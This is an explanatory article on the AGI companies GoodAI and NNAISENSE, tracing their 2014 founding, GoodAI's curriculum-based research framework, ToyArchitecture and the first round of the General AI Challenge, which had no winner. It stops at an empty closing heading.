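# GoodAI and NNAISENSE: two independent European AGI companies founded in 2014

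## What were GoodAI and NNAISENSE, and why were they founded?

GoodAI and NNAISENSE are small European companies founded in 2014 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and carry out most tasks a human can. GoodAI is based in Prague. Its founder, Marek Rosa, runs a computer-game studio and started the company with his own money. NNAISENSE, pronounced like "nascence", is based in Lugano, Switzerland. Five researchers from a local AI institute founded it, and it later raised venture capital. The best known is Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-inventor of a kind of neural network that Google, Microsoft and Baidu were using by 2015.

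Neither company has built general AI. GoodAI now works on AI characters for games, software agents with long-term memory, and drone swarms. The German fund manager ACATIS (2025) announced on 2 October 2025 that it had bought all of NNAISENSE, which now develops a model for investing.

### General AI and the methods behind it

Most AI is narrow. In *Marek Rosa*, an interview with the Prague organisation prg.ai, Rosa explained that the developer of a narrow system picks the task, trains the system for it and knows how to score the result. A general system has to adapt to tasks its developer did not know in advance. This makes progress towards general AI hard to measure, because there is no obvious score like the one for a program that sorts photographs. Rosa dealt with this by treating general AI as narrow AI with one unusual task, that of improving learning algorithms.

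Both companies worked with neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. To train the network, a developer runs examples through it, measures the error and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Deep learning is the same kind of training applied to networks with many layers of units.

A recurrent network feeds part of its output back into itself, so it can use earlier parts of a sequence. That suits speech, text and the control of machines, where the right response depends on what came before. Early recurrent networks were bad at learning from events far apart, because the error signal faded as it travelled back through many steps. Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds memory cells that can hold a value over many steps, and learned gates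 that control what enters a cell and when the rest of the network can read it. Schmidhuber described LSTM as "five lines of code" in a 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek profile, *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget*.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. The system tries actions without being shown the correct one, and shifts towards those that earn reward. This is difficult when the reward arrives long after the action that earned it. GoodAI's first milestone was a program that learned in this way to play the video game Pong from screen pixels and a reward signal, as Rosa reported in *Announcing GoodAI* (2015). Schmidhuber's group had combined reinforcement learning with recurrent networks in 2013 to drive a simulated car from video.

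### The field in 2014 and 2015

Deep learning had begun to win contests by large margins. In the ImageNet contest, programs label photographs, and a program makes an error when its five best guesses don't include the right label. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) gives the error rates as 25.77% in 2011, 15.31% in 2012, 11.20% in 2013, 6.66% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015. CERN's short biography *Schmidhuber, Jürgen* credits his team in Lugano with the first wins by deep networks in official computer-vision contests, in 2011, and in a medical-imaging contest on cancer detection, in 2012.

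The large technology companies noticed, and academics who had spent decades on an unfashionable method became, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, celebrities whom top companies sought out. In January 2014, the month in which Rosa's team started work, Google bought the London company DeepMind for about $500 million. IDSIA, the Lugano institute where Schmidhuber worked, pointed out in *Google acquires the AI company DeepMind* that the DeepMind founder Shane Legg had been a doctoral student in Schmidhuber's group and that Daan Wierstra, DeepMind's fourth member, had also come from it. Google was also taking up the group's methods, and in 2015 USI, the university in Lugano, published a notice titled *Google adopts Swiss-made voice recognition technology*.

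Better photograph labelling did not show how to build general AI. After describing the car-driving networks, *On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) concedes that real brains are more powerful in many ways, above all because they learn a predictive model. It proposes joining such a model to a reinforcement learner. Rosa instead planned an artificial brain that developers would assemble from modules, and he expected it to take ten years or more. In the *Marek Rosa* interview, he recalled thinking that an "AI winter", a period in which interest and money dry up, might be coming, "or autumn". He reasoned that he could carry on regardless if he had talented people, a good idea and a road map.

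That forecast was badly wrong, but the reasoning behind it helps explain why someone would found a company like GoodAI. If nobody knew the right method, a rich competitor had no decisive lead, and a small group whose funders didn't need quick returns might choose a better one. Schmidhuber made the same bet, and as late as 2018 he told Bloomberg Businessweek that "it will only take a small team like ours to make an AGI".

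### GoodAI: a research team inside a games studio

Rosa started out as a programmer and moved into management. He founded Keen Software House, an independent studio in Prague best known for Space Engineers, a game in which players build ships and stations in space. The game had sold more than two million copies by the time of ASM's *Marek Rosa*, a biographical note, and its success gave him the means to pursue general AI. This had been his goal since he was 15, according to a line from GoodAI's website quoted at the start of AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016).

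In January 2014 Rosa set up a team inside the studio to work only on general AI. The team stayed out of public view for more than a year, then gave its first public talk at the Czech Technical University. A few weeks later, on 8 April 2015, Rosa presented the project in *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment* (Rosa, 2015). The team then had 15 computer scientists and engineers. He warned readers that the AI was not being built for video games, although games could use it.

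Rosa justified the project by arguing that AI could improve itself. If a team built a computer with the mental ability of a smart human, they could ask it to design a better version of its own hardware and software. That version could then do the same, and so on. Rosa expected the gains to compound until the machine far exceeded its makers and could take over the work of invention, from curing diseases to harvesting asteroids. He called it a "final invention", in a good sense, and this expectation is why he thought general AI was worth more than any product he could sell along the way. This depends on each round of improvement making the next one no harder, and Rosa offered no evidence for that.

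It also explains how he organised the work. He told prg.ai that he preferred to work on general AI from the start, even if that meant being "completely stuck for the first five years". He did not want to assign separate teams to narrow problems and hope that their results would some day add up.

On 7 July 2015, Rosa announced GoodAI as a separate sister company of Keen Software House, with himself as head of both. He had explained in April that he wanted a separate company because potential business partners might find it confusing to deal with a game developer. GoodAI released its design tool, Brain Simulator, on the same day as the announcement. Two weeks later, Rosa (2015) wrote that about 25 people were leaving by bus for the team's first conference on general AI, in Berlin. AI Business reported 30 researchers in July 2016, but GoodAI's own chronology lists a research and development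 team of 20 that August.

Outside reaction was friendly and mostly curious. Wawro (2015), in *With $10M invested, Space Engineers dev launches its own AI firm*, found it interesting that a game developer would expand its AI research this way. By September, The Next Web, a general technology publication, had covered the story in *Meet the man searching for an A.I. that will solve everything* (2015). Players were more divided. Under the July announcement, some offered congratulations and others asked where that week's Space Engineers update was. Keen had sold the game before finishing it, and one buyer predicted that the studio would now neglect it and spend the money on AI. Rosa had tried to prevent this worry in April by writing that his game teams had more money than they could spend in years.

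### NNAISENSE: a company out of a Swiss institute

NNAISENSE came out of the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Lugano, known by its Italian initials, IDSIA. Angelo Dalle Molle, an Italian businessman who made a fortune from the artichoke-flavoured aperitif Cynar, founded the institute in 1988. He dreamed of a utopia in which intelligent machines did the labour. In an account for IDSIA's 35th anniversary, USI (2023), one of the two universities with which it is now affiliated, says that the official Mauro Martinoni visited in 1993, when the idea was to close it. A man in shorts and a T-shirt received him, but conversations with two of the researchers gave him more hope. By 1997, according to IDSIA, a Business Week survey ranked it fourth in biologically inspired computer science, behind much larger institutions.

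Schmidhuber was one of the institute's early hires. He grew up in Bavaria and received his doctorate from the Technical University of Munich in 1991. Like Rosa, he traces his ambition to the age of about 15, when he decided to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. He had admired physics as a boy, but he told Bloomberg Businessweek that one can go a step further than studying how the world works and "build a better physicist".

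The company dates from September 2014, according to the Swiss directory startup.ch. Bloomberg Businessweek wrote that Schmidhuber set it up with "four former students", and other accounts have described the founders in the same way. The careers of the four do not bear this out:

- Faustino Gomez, the chief executive, took his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2003 and only then joined IDSIA, where he worked with Schmidhuber as a postdoctoral and later a senior researcher, as Machine Design's *Faustino Gomez* records.
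- Jan Koutník took his in Prague, at the university where Rosa later gave his first talk, and came to IDSIA in 2009. The Org's *Jan Koutník* lists him as NNAISENSE's director of intelligent automation from September 2016 to January 2023.
- Jonathan Masci was a doctoral student at IDSIA from 2010 to 2014 and became chief scientist for deep learning, according to The Org's *Jonathan Masci*.
- Bas Steunebrink had also been a researcher at IDSIA.

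"Former IDSIA researchers", the wording in PR Newswire's *Alma Mundi Ventures invests in AI startup Nnaisense*, is therefore the safer description. The European Commission's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* lists Schmidhuber as NNAISENSE's former president and as co-chair of a centre for generative AI at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology. According to their career records, Koutník stayed at IDSIA until August 2016 and Masci held a university post until that November, so NNAISENSE was probably not a full-time job for either of them in its first two years.

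One reason to found NNAISENSE when the institute already existed was to retain staff. Many of the employees whom Bloomberg Businessweek met in 2018 were Schmidhuber's former students, and he said that paying them private-sector rates for ambitious projects kept them in Lugano and away from employers such as DeepMind. Another reason was the company's goal. DataCareer's *NNAISENSE*, a company profile from about 2017, gives the ultimate aim as "marketing general-purpose AIs", and Startupticker's *Alma Mundi Ventures invests in AI startup Nnaisense* described the firm that year as an AGI start-up. The later profile on startup.ch lists only industrial inspection, modelling and control as the company's purpose in 2014. The older descriptions deserve more weight because they were written closer to the founding, though none dates from that year.

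Both companies meant to find customers early. In April 2015 Rosa listed short-term commercial uses among his goals for the next 3 to 12 months, so long as they did not sacrifice the long-term mission. NNAISENSE had projects in several industries by the beginning of 2017. EghtesadOnline's *AI Pioneer Wants to Build the Renaissance Machine of the Future* (2017) described Schmidhuber teaching a machine to park a car, trade stocks and find flaws in steel because he believed such varied training would lead to an AI able to solve any problem. It said his theories "tend to carry weight". Bloomberg Businessweek, however, reported that much of the field had decided to ignore him after years of public quarrels over who had invented what, though the magazine thought he was often right.

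### Timeline, 2014 to 2026

| Date | Company | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | GoodAI | Rosa starts an AI team inside Keen Software House | Rosa |
| September 2014 | NNAISENSE | Five IDSIA researchers found the company in Lugano | startup.ch |
| July 2015 | GoodAI | Rosa announces GoodAI as a separate company | Rosa |
| December 2016 | NNAISENSE | A model car parks itself at the NIPS conference, in a project with Audi | PR Newswire |
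| January 2017 | NNAISENSE | Alma Mundi Ventures announces an investment | PR Newswire |
| February 2017 | GoodAI | The General AI Challenge, a prize contest, opens | GoodAI |
| 2017 | NNAISENSE | The company wins the Learning to Run contest at NIPS | Bloomberg Businessweek |
| January 2018 | GoodAI | A second Challenge round opens, on the race to build AI | GoodAI |
| December 2018 | NNAISENSE | A German technology group invests | startup.ch |
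| December 2019 | GoodAI | The company publishes its Badger architecture | GoodAI |
| August 2020 | GoodAI | A grants programme for outside researchers begins | GoodAI |
| August 2022 | NNAISENSE | The company releases a library of evolutionary algorithms | startup.ch |
| November 2022 | GoodAI | Work on an AI game turns to large language models | GoodAI |
| February 2024 | GoodAI | The company releases a test of long-term memory for AI agents | GoodAI |
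| October 2025 | NNAISENSE | ACATIS announces that it has bought the company | ACATIS |
| June 2026 | GoodAI | Rosa lists Space Engineers 2, the game AI People and autonomous agents, including drone swarms, as his current work | Rosa |

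## How did GoodAI first plan to build general AI?

GoodAI planned to teach a program one skill after another, as a school teaches a child, until the program could keep learning by itself. During its first public year, the company was still trying out various approaches with its design tool, Brain Simulator. In *GoodAI*, a preview of the research roadmap, Rosa (2015) described a more definite method. His team chose some simple game environments, worked out which abilities a program would need to do well in them, and listed those abilities as requirements.

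Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) published the full plan that November in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*. The paper contains definitions, arguments and a programme of work, but no experiments. They called it a work in progress and hoped other researchers would help refine it.

### Intelligence as search

Rosa and Feyereisl treat intelligence as a tool for solving problems, and problem-solving as a kind of search. An agent, meaning a program that acts in an environment, could do an enormous number of things, but only a few would solve its problem. It has to find a good one with limited time, memory and energy.

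A skill is anything that helps with this search, even imperfectly. It may narrow the search to fewer candidates, diversify it so that the agent doesn't keep trying versions of one idea, or steer it towards more promising candidates.

This definition is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. The two men use "skill" interchangeably with ability, heuristic, strategy, algorithm and shortcut, so detecting an edge in a picture and understanding language are both skills. They can therefore use the same terms for hand-written code and learned behaviour. To compare two skills, a researcher would need to measure how much each one shortens a given search, and GoodAI did not yet have a way to do this.

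In this view, the most valuable skill is the ability to use existing skills to learn new ones faster. An agent with that ability could improve its own learning, which was Rosa's reason for wanting general AI. On this point, the framework cites work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, two of NNAISENSE's founders.

### Gradual and guided learning

Gradual learning is GoodAI's name for acquiring skills in order, each built on earlier ones and learned faster because of them. Rosa and Feyereisl use the example of a newborn child who has to learn to get to the airport. If she starts from nothing, she has almost no chance, because there are too many possible situations and movements to explore. If her parents first teach her to crawl and then to walk, she can use those skills when she later tries to reach the airport.

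Learning the parts of a task in order could greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from GoodAI, suppose that an agent has 10 possible actions at each step, that only one sequence of 8 actions reaches the goal, and that the agent finds out whether it has succeeded only at the end. It may have to try all 10⁸ (100 million) sequences. If a teacher also rewards the agent for getting the first 4 actions right, the agent has to try at most 10⁴ (10,000) first halves. It keeps the right one and then tries at most 10,000 second halves. The worst case falls from 100 million attempts to 20,000, which is 5,000 times fewer. In general, dividing a sequence of *n* steps, with *b* choices at each, into *k* equal parts reduces the worst case from *bⁿ* to *k* × *b*^(*n*/*k*).

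The saving depends on the teacher knowing a useful halfway point. If the first lesson isn't part of the solution, the agent spends up to 10,000 attempts on it and still faces the original 100 million. The agent also has to remember the first half while it learns the second, which neural networks often fail to do. The real saving is usually smaller, because most learning programs use their errors to help choose what to change instead of searching blindly.

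GoodAI wanted learning to be guided as well as gradual. In guided learning, a teacher who already has the relevant skills decides what the agent should learn next. In *GoodAI One Year Later*, Rosa (2016) argued that an AI without a curriculum (an ordered set of training tasks) would waste time exploring what evolution and society had already explored.

According to the framework, a teacher can also start before anyone knows the final goal, just as parents teach a child to walk without knowing whether she will become a dentist. The teacher might have more control over the result, too. An agent that can already walk and open doors will probably use those skills to reach the airport, so it is less likely to invent an unexpected and harmful way to get there.

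### What to build in and what to teach

An agent needs some skills from the start to be able to learn at all, and programmers write these into the system. Rosa and Feyereisl call them intrinsic skills and compare them to the general predispositions that evolution gives humans, who then learn most of what they know during their lives. An agent with more built-in skills learns faster at first, but the assumptions behind those skills may make it less general.

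GoodAI organised its staff around this division. By August 2016, according to Rosa, a "Brain group" was implementing the hard-coded skills, while a "School group" designed the tasks that would teach the rest. Both worked from a roadmap, a partly ordered list of skills with an order based on Jean Piaget's account of child development. The plan also covered safety and an institute to compare different groups' roadmaps.

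Rosa (2016), in *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review*, explained that researchers could not jump to a skill in the middle of the list, because each skill was a step toward the next. Under the framework, chess therefore remained an open problem until an agent learned it by building on earlier, simpler skills, even though computers had long since beaten people at it.

A year earlier, *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) had made a similar proposal to teach a machine to communicate in language, step by step, in a simple environment. That environment consisted only of language, whereas GoodAI wanted its agent to see a simulated world as well.

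### The School for AI

GoodAI released the School for AI on 1 December 2016 as an addition to Brain Simulator. According to GoodAI's manual, *School for AI*, the software's smallest unit was a single exercise, such as "5+6=?". Many exercises of the same kind made up a learning task, which ideally taught one new skill, and a sequence of learning tasks made up a curriculum.

The agent received two views of its surroundings, a wide one at low resolution and a small, sharp one that it could move. It also received text, other data and a reward signal. It could take 13 actions, including moving, turning, shifting its gaze and picking things up. These inputs and outputs stayed the same in every environment, so a researcher could run the same agent in Pong, Tetris and GoodAI's own two- and three-dimensional worlds without redesigning it. *GoodAI Releases School for AI* (Rosa, 2016) describes the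 first learning tasks, which covered basic skills such as detecting objects, classifying colours and finding a path.

By default, an agent passed a task when it behaved correctly 20 times in a row. If it did not do this within a set number of exercises, the School paused the simulation. The School generated new exercises and tested the agent while it learned, so there was no separate exam.

Twenty correct answers in a row is a strict standard, because an agent guessing between two options would get any given 20 right only about once in a million times. But passing shows only that the agent has the skill. To show gradual learning, a researcher would also have to find that the agent learned the later tasks faster than one that had skipped the earlier tasks.

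GoodAI also ran into a practical problem: it had no easy way to tell an agent what a task was before the two shared a language. It therefore moved language learning towards the start of the curriculum, which was meant to carry the agent through the later stages of this sequence:

| Stage | What the AI can do | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since no code exists yet | It does not learn |
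| 1 | Use built-in skills, such as the ability to learn gradually | It has learned nothing so far |
| 2 | Use simple general skills and a simple language | It copies a teacher, corrects its errors and explores little |
| 3 | Reason, use specialised skills and explore effectively | The teacher gives instructions and feedback mostly in language |
| 4 | Carry out most tasks at human level | It keeps learning without a set goal and improves itself beyond human level |

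Rosa and Feyereisl set no dates or pass marks for these stages, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to evaluate general AI as a whole. Most of the difficulty is between stages 2 and 4, where the agent must go from copying a teacher to directing its own learning.

### The framework's own criticisms

Rosa and Feyereisl devote a chapter to what could go wrong. Their most practical worry is that designing tasks and supervising the agent could become unmanageable if GoodAI got the balance between the agent and its curriculum wrong. The simpler the agent, the more it has to learn from the curriculum.

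They also return to the example of the child on her way to the airport. Her parents teach her to walk because they don't know how to fly. Flying might be better, but she may never discover it because she will walk every time. Earlier in the framework, the same habit was an advantage because it made her behaviour more predictable. GoodAI could not have that predictability without some risk of missing better methods, because both come from the agent's preference for what its teachers already know.

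Other objections concern the later stages. Nothing guaranteed that the agent would keep working properly once its teachers stopped giving direct rewards. Outside researchers might also find it hard to help, because a solution had to build on the agent's existing skills and they might need a copy of GoodAI's current system before they could start. Without a mathematical theory, GoodAI also had no good way to measure how hard a task was or to work out the best order for teaching skills.

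### Is a hand-made curriculum the efficient route?

GoodAI assumed that a well-designed curriculum speeds up learning in machines as it does in people, but this has held up only in some settings. Wu (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested thousands of orderings on standard datasets and found that random order did as well as easy-to-hard order, or better. A curriculum did help when training time was short or the data contained errors. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) notes that curricula seem fundamental to how animals and people learn, yet largely irrelevant in many machine-learning settings. The comparison with a child is therefore weak evidence that a curriculum will help a machine.

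More recent studies of language models have had mixed results. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained six small and medium-sized models on arithmetic and logic problems, with the same amount of training for each ordering. They found no consistent benefit from starting with easy problems. On arithmetic problems with 11 or more steps, for instance, one model improved from 3% correct to 27% after training in random order and to 28% after training in easy-to-hard order. Larger models might behave differently, and a curriculum might still speed up learning without improving the final score.

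Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, found that a curriculum clearly helped on a different kind of task. They linked school mathematics problems into chains, so that a model needed each answer to solve the next problem, and rewarded it only for the final answer. When they trained a model on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five, its accuracy on five-problem chains rose from 3.57% to 9.82%. Training only on the longest chains, or on a random mix of lengths, did not improve accuracy on long chains. They also proved that, under their assumptions, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length without a curriculum, and far more slowly with one. The calculation with 8 actions shows the same effect.

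The most likely explanation for the difference is how often a model earns a reward before it has learned much. A model that already succeeds fairly often can learn from problems in any order, while one that almost never succeeds needs easier problems first. This can't fully explain the difference, because a random mix also contains easy problems, and it worked in one study and failed in the other. Summarising the wider literature, *Level Up* (2026) similarly reports gains on long reinforcement-learning tasks and none where the training budget is large and the data are clean.

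GoodAI had good reason to care about the order in which its agents learned, since they were meant to learn long tasks with rare rewards, but its plan to have people design that order by hand is harder to defend. Wang, Lehman and colleagues argue in *Enhanced POET* (2020) that people are bad at choosing stepping stones. Their program invents obstacle courses for simulated walkers by randomly changing courses that its walkers can already handle. It discards those that are too easy or too hard, and regularly tests whether a walker trained on one course does better on another than that course's current walker. In one example, a walker that keeps a leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but the same gait gets it over high stumps. A teacher who judged it on flat ground would have discarded it. The program solved many courses that the other methods they tried could not.

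Since then, researchers have automated much of the teacher's job. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) scores each level by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. The score is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, and highest for those it solves half the time. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes systems in which a language model writes the tasks and their rewards. None of these language models existed in 2016, but GoodAI knew of an alternative to writing tasks by hand. Its framework cites Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, in which a program keeps looking for the simplest problem it cannot yet solve.

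GoodAI saw at least part of the difficulty. Its web page *School for AI*, which has the same title as the manual, lists taking little effort to create as one mark of a good curriculum. The company also planned to revise its curricula based on how agents performed. But its staff still had to write the learning tasks, and the roadmap called for an agent that could do most of what humans can.

### ToyArchitecture

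GoodAI also needed an agent that could learn from the curriculum. Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues (2019) presented a design for one in *ToyArchitecture*. They thought deep networks needed too much data, reused too little of what they had learned, and were too hard to interpret. They wanted one simple system that could learn a model of its world, plan and act in it, and whose workings researchers could inspect. They called it a toy because they put simplicity ahead of performance.

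The system consists of modules, called Experts, arranged in layers. (GoodAI's later Badger design uses the same word for a different kind of module.) Each module in the bottom layer receives part of the incoming data, such as one area of an image, and processes it as follows:

1. It compares the input with a fixed number of stored patterns and picks the closest. This reduces a complicated image to a single label, such as "pattern 12".
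2. It compares the latest labels with short sequences that it has seen before, and predicts what comes next. If A and B have led to C 30 times and to D 10 times, it gives C a probability of about 75%.
3. It combines the recent and predicted labels and passes the result up to the next layer, where another module treats it as its own input.
4. It receives context from above, which helps when the same recent labels could lead to several different outcomes.

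A module looks for a new sequence only when its label changes, so higher layers update less often and cover longer stretches of time. For example, the bottom layer might track individual movements while a higher layer tracks the agent's progress from room to room.

Each input can include the action the agent has just taken, so the system stores actions in its patterns and has no separate machinery for them. In a driving task, for example, a pattern combines a view of the road with a steering command. To act, the module picks the pattern it should bring about next and carries out the command stored with it.

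Because a module may be able to predict an event that it can't cause, it also counts how often a step followed when it had tried to bring that step about. Vítků and colleagues call this the influence model. It lets the system learn which parts of its world it can control.

To plan, a module scores its stored sequences. For each future step in a sequence, it multiplies four numbers: the expected reward at that step, the module's influence over reaching it, the probability that the sequence is under way, and a discount for delay. The highest product becomes the sequence's score. A module can plan only a few steps ahead, so longer plans depend on the layers above, which send down the expected reward for each of their own possible next states. A high module may set a region of a map as the goal, and the modules below it work out the individual moves. The design resembles STRIPS, a 1971 planning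 program that chose actions by their preconditions and effects, except that ToyArchitecture learns its sequences from data.

Vítků and colleagues demonstrated these mechanisms in five small experiments. A single module with 60 patterns learned a video of 434 frames and could replay it from memory. A single module trained on a recording of someone saying the numbers one to nine got stuck repeating two words, because the silences between words looked alike and it could not predict which number came next. Three stacked modules replayed the recording correctly, which is good evidence that context from higher layers works as intended.

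Two modules watched the game Pong without playing it and competed to explain the same picture. One came to represent the ball and the other the paddle. In a grid of tiles, a two-layer agent learned to find a reward and return to it. The lower module could detect the reward only two actions ahead, so the upper one had to guide it into the area. Average reward rose over ten runs, but the agent did very badly in at least one run in which it had grouped its experiences poorly. A single module learned to drive on a simulated race track, both from a human's example and from rewards for staying on the road. It also managed new tracks with the same colours, though its designers thought its learning was close to memorisation.

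These are modest tasks, and Vítků and colleagues wrote that the system was "far behind its DL-based counterparts" (DL stands for deep learning). They traced its biggest practical weakness to the way the modules learn. Each ToyArchitecture module groups its own inputs, and a higher module has no efficient way to correct a lower one that has discarded a detail the higher one needs. In a deep network, an error at the output leads to changes in every layer.

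The design also fell short of the 2016 plan. GoodAI had favoured networks that start small and grow as they learn, but ToyArchitecture's designers fixed the number of patterns and the connections between modules in advance. None of the five experiments took an agent through a series of tasks to see whether earlier tasks made later ones easier. Vítků's team listed gradual learning among the problems they still had to solve.

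## What did the General AI Challenge ask for, and why did its first round have no winner?

GoodAI also asked outsiders to solve gradual learning. On 15 February 2017, the company opened the General AI Challenge, a series of prize contests. Rosa allocated $5 million for prizes over several years, half the amount he had used to fund the company (Rosa, 2017, *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*). He hoped that contestants would widen the range of approaches and that he might hire some of them.

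The first round, on gradual learning, ran for six months and offered $50,000 in prizes. According to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, $30,000 was for the agents that completed a secret series of tasks in the fewest steps. The other $20,000 was for the ideas a jury judged most promising, and an entrant could win it without a working agent. Rosa wrote that GoodAI would probably run the round again if nobody passed.

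### A conversation in bytes

At each step, the environment sent the agent only one byte, which could stand for a letter, and a reward of −1, 0 or 1. The agent sent one byte back (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017, *General AI Challenge Round One*). The software was a version of CommAI-env, which Facebook's AI researchers had built to test whether a machine can learn through simple language. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia who advised the Challenge, was delighted with the choice because participants could work on reinforcement learning "without the complexities of vision" (Hernández-Orallo, 2017, *A blogpost about how the General AI Challenge is different*).

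The harder tasks, called mini-tasks, came from Facebook. *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) gives several sample exchanges. In one, the environment sends "description: C or D; verify: CCCC." The agent must decide whether the string CCCC contains only the letters C and D. It does, so the agent should send "true." An agent that has not yet learned the format might send "fkljfd." instead, and the environment then replies "wrong; correct: true." When an agent answers correctly, the environment confirms it and may add a reward.

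Anyone who reads English can do this at once, but the agent had to learn from the stream itself that a full stop ends a message, that "or" joins two options, and that the text after "correct:" is the answer it should have given.

Baroni and colleagues arranged the mini-tasks in five sets. The first used a single repeated pattern, and the next three introduced "or", "and" and "not". In the fifth, the agent had to write a suitable string instead of checking one. An agent that had learned to check strings should have learned to write them much faster, and GoodAI wanted to see this kind of speed-up.

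GoodAI thought that even the first mini-tasks would be extremely complex for an agent with no prior knowledge, so it added simpler micro-tasks, each meant to teach one skill that the mini-tasks required. In the easiest micro-task, the agent only had to work out which character was correct and keep sending it.

Contestants could train their agents on these public tasks or on any others. GoodAI then tested the agents on a secret curriculum, so nobody could win by writing the answers into the program.

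### How GoodAI kept score

In the code GoodAI released for the General AI Challenge, an agent by default had to give 10 correct answers in a row to solve one version of a micro-task, half as many as the School for AI required. It had to do this within 50 questions of receiving all the information it needed. If it failed, it could keep practising for a while, but success no longer counted, and it then faced a new version of the same task. It moved on to the next task only after solving enough versions in time.

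The environment gave no signal when one task ended and another began, and the agent could not ask to go back to an earlier one.

Feyereisl and colleagues defined gradual learning by counting steps. Write ρ(*A*, *T*) for the number of steps that agent *A* needs to complete task *T*. The agent shows gradual learning if it completes a third task faster because it has already learned two others:

ρ(*A* after *T*₁ and *T*₂, *T*₃) < ρ(*A*, *T*₃)

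The agent also had to keep its old skills. After learning the third task, it could take at most *c* times as many steps to complete the second task as it had before, where *c* is a constant for that agent. The prize would go to the agent that completed the whole curriculum within 24 hours in the fewest steps.

The organisers conceded that meeting the first condition did not prove gradual learning. For example, an agent might speed up simply because it had got used to the format.

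They also looked for a way to measure how hard each task was, which GoodAI's 2016 framework had lacked. They proposed finding the smallest model that predicts a task as well as possible and measuring how much information that model has to store. For example, if it must distinguish four equally likely situations, the measure is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. They had preliminary results for some tasks but left using the measure to build better curricula for future work.

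### Thirteen entries and no winner

More than 500 people from 56 countries registered, and 13 submissions arrived by the August deadline (Rosa, 2017, *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*). Eight of the submissions included an agent.

GoodAI built the secret curriculum by changing and extending the public one. It also added a "scrambler" to favour general solutions. GoodAI later considered using the scrambler in tests on people to remove the advantage of prior knowledge, so it probably replaced familiar symbols with arbitrary ones. GoodAI ran the agents with and without the scrambler, and none completed the curriculum. The best came close to completing 25% of the tasks, and some spent the full 24 hours on the first one.

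That left the prize for ideas, for which GoodAI staff first read the papers without looking at how the agents had performed, and shortlisted six. The four entrants with the best papers also had the best agents, which suggests that the readers could tell which ideas were workable. The final jury included Tomas Mikolov of Facebook, co-author of the 2015 roadmap that resembled GoodAI's, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville.

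The jury awarded no first prize because it could not separate the four leading entries and judged that none was close enough to a robust method. It split the $7,000 second prize among Dan Barry, a former NASA astronaut with a robotics company; Andrés del Campo Novales, a software engineer at Microsoft; Andreas Ipp, a physicist at TU Wien; and Susumu Katayama, an assistant professor at the University of Miyazaki. Ipp received the most points and also won a graphics card.

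Katayama's agent shows how a reasonable method could fail. *MagicHaskeller-based Incrementally Learning Agent* (Katayama, 2018) describes a program that writes other programs. It combines functions from a library into every valid program, shortest first, and tests each against what the agent has seen so far. It can add a useful program to the library as a new building block, which later programs can use in a single step. The agent can then reach solutions that would otherwise be too long to find. This is close to GoodAI's idea of a skill that shortens the search for other skills.

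Katayama expected the agent to reach micro-task 12, but it got stuck at 7.2, where it had to discard the first word of the input. The agent instead found a program that looked up the feedback it had previously received for that input and discarded the first word of that feedback. This program worked only once the agent had seen enough examples to fill its memory, and the environment switched to a new version of the task before then. Katayama concluded that the agent should have penalised lookups more heavily so that it would try the direct solution first, but he did not have time to change this. He also thought he had built in too much specialised knowledge.

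### Why did everyone fail?

People had warned GoodAI that the task was very hard. Baroni and colleagues conjectured that no current method could solve the mini-tasks without "astronomical amounts of training examples". The programmer Frank Buss, commenting on Rosa's announcement, predicted that nobody would complete the curriculum. He had tried the easiest micro-task himself and couldn't solve it until he read the code. GoodAI's Martin Poliak replied that some testers had also failed the early tasks, but that at least one person had solved each task.

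Buss also asked for a series of micro-tasks that would lead up to the hardest examples in the rules. Poliak said that GoodAI did not have one yet, but promised that the secret curriculum would advance in small steps. GoodAI was therefore asking contestants for an agent that could benefit from a good curriculum before the company knew how to write one for its hardest examples.

The field was also small, as fewer than 3% of the people who registered submitted anything. In OpenAI's *Retro Contest*, which had agents play the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, 229 of 923 registered teams submitted solutions, or about 25%. The comparison is rough because GoodAI counted people and OpenAI counted teams. OpenAI had a public leaderboard, and GoodAI later considered adding one to keep contestants motivated. Del Campo Novales discovered the Challenge two months before the deadline and worked on it for almost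 150 hours in his spare time. He said his submission "was not yet what I wanted it to be". With more entrants and more time, the best agent would probably have got further, though perhaps not to the end.

GoodAI's scoring made the failure less informative than it could have been. Agents had to pass each task before seeing the next, so Katayama's agent may have been able to solve later tasks that it never reached. GoodAI gave its main prize only for completing every task, whereas OpenAI's contest awarded points for partial success. OpenAI could therefore rank its entrants even though its contest was also far from solved, with a best score of 4,692 out of a theoretical 10,000.

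Some of the difficulty was unrelated to gradual learning. GoodAI found that allowing all 256 values of a byte had caused unnecessary technical trouble, so it planned to restrict the next round to printable characters. It also planned to give agents more time on each version of a task, which might have kept Katayama's agent from failing.

The result is therefore good evidence that nobody had a ready-made method for gradual learning in 2017. It is weak evidence about whether GoodAI's approach could work, because the few entrants, most of them part-time, had at most six months, and because the contest mixed the main problem with several others.

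### The repeat that did not happen

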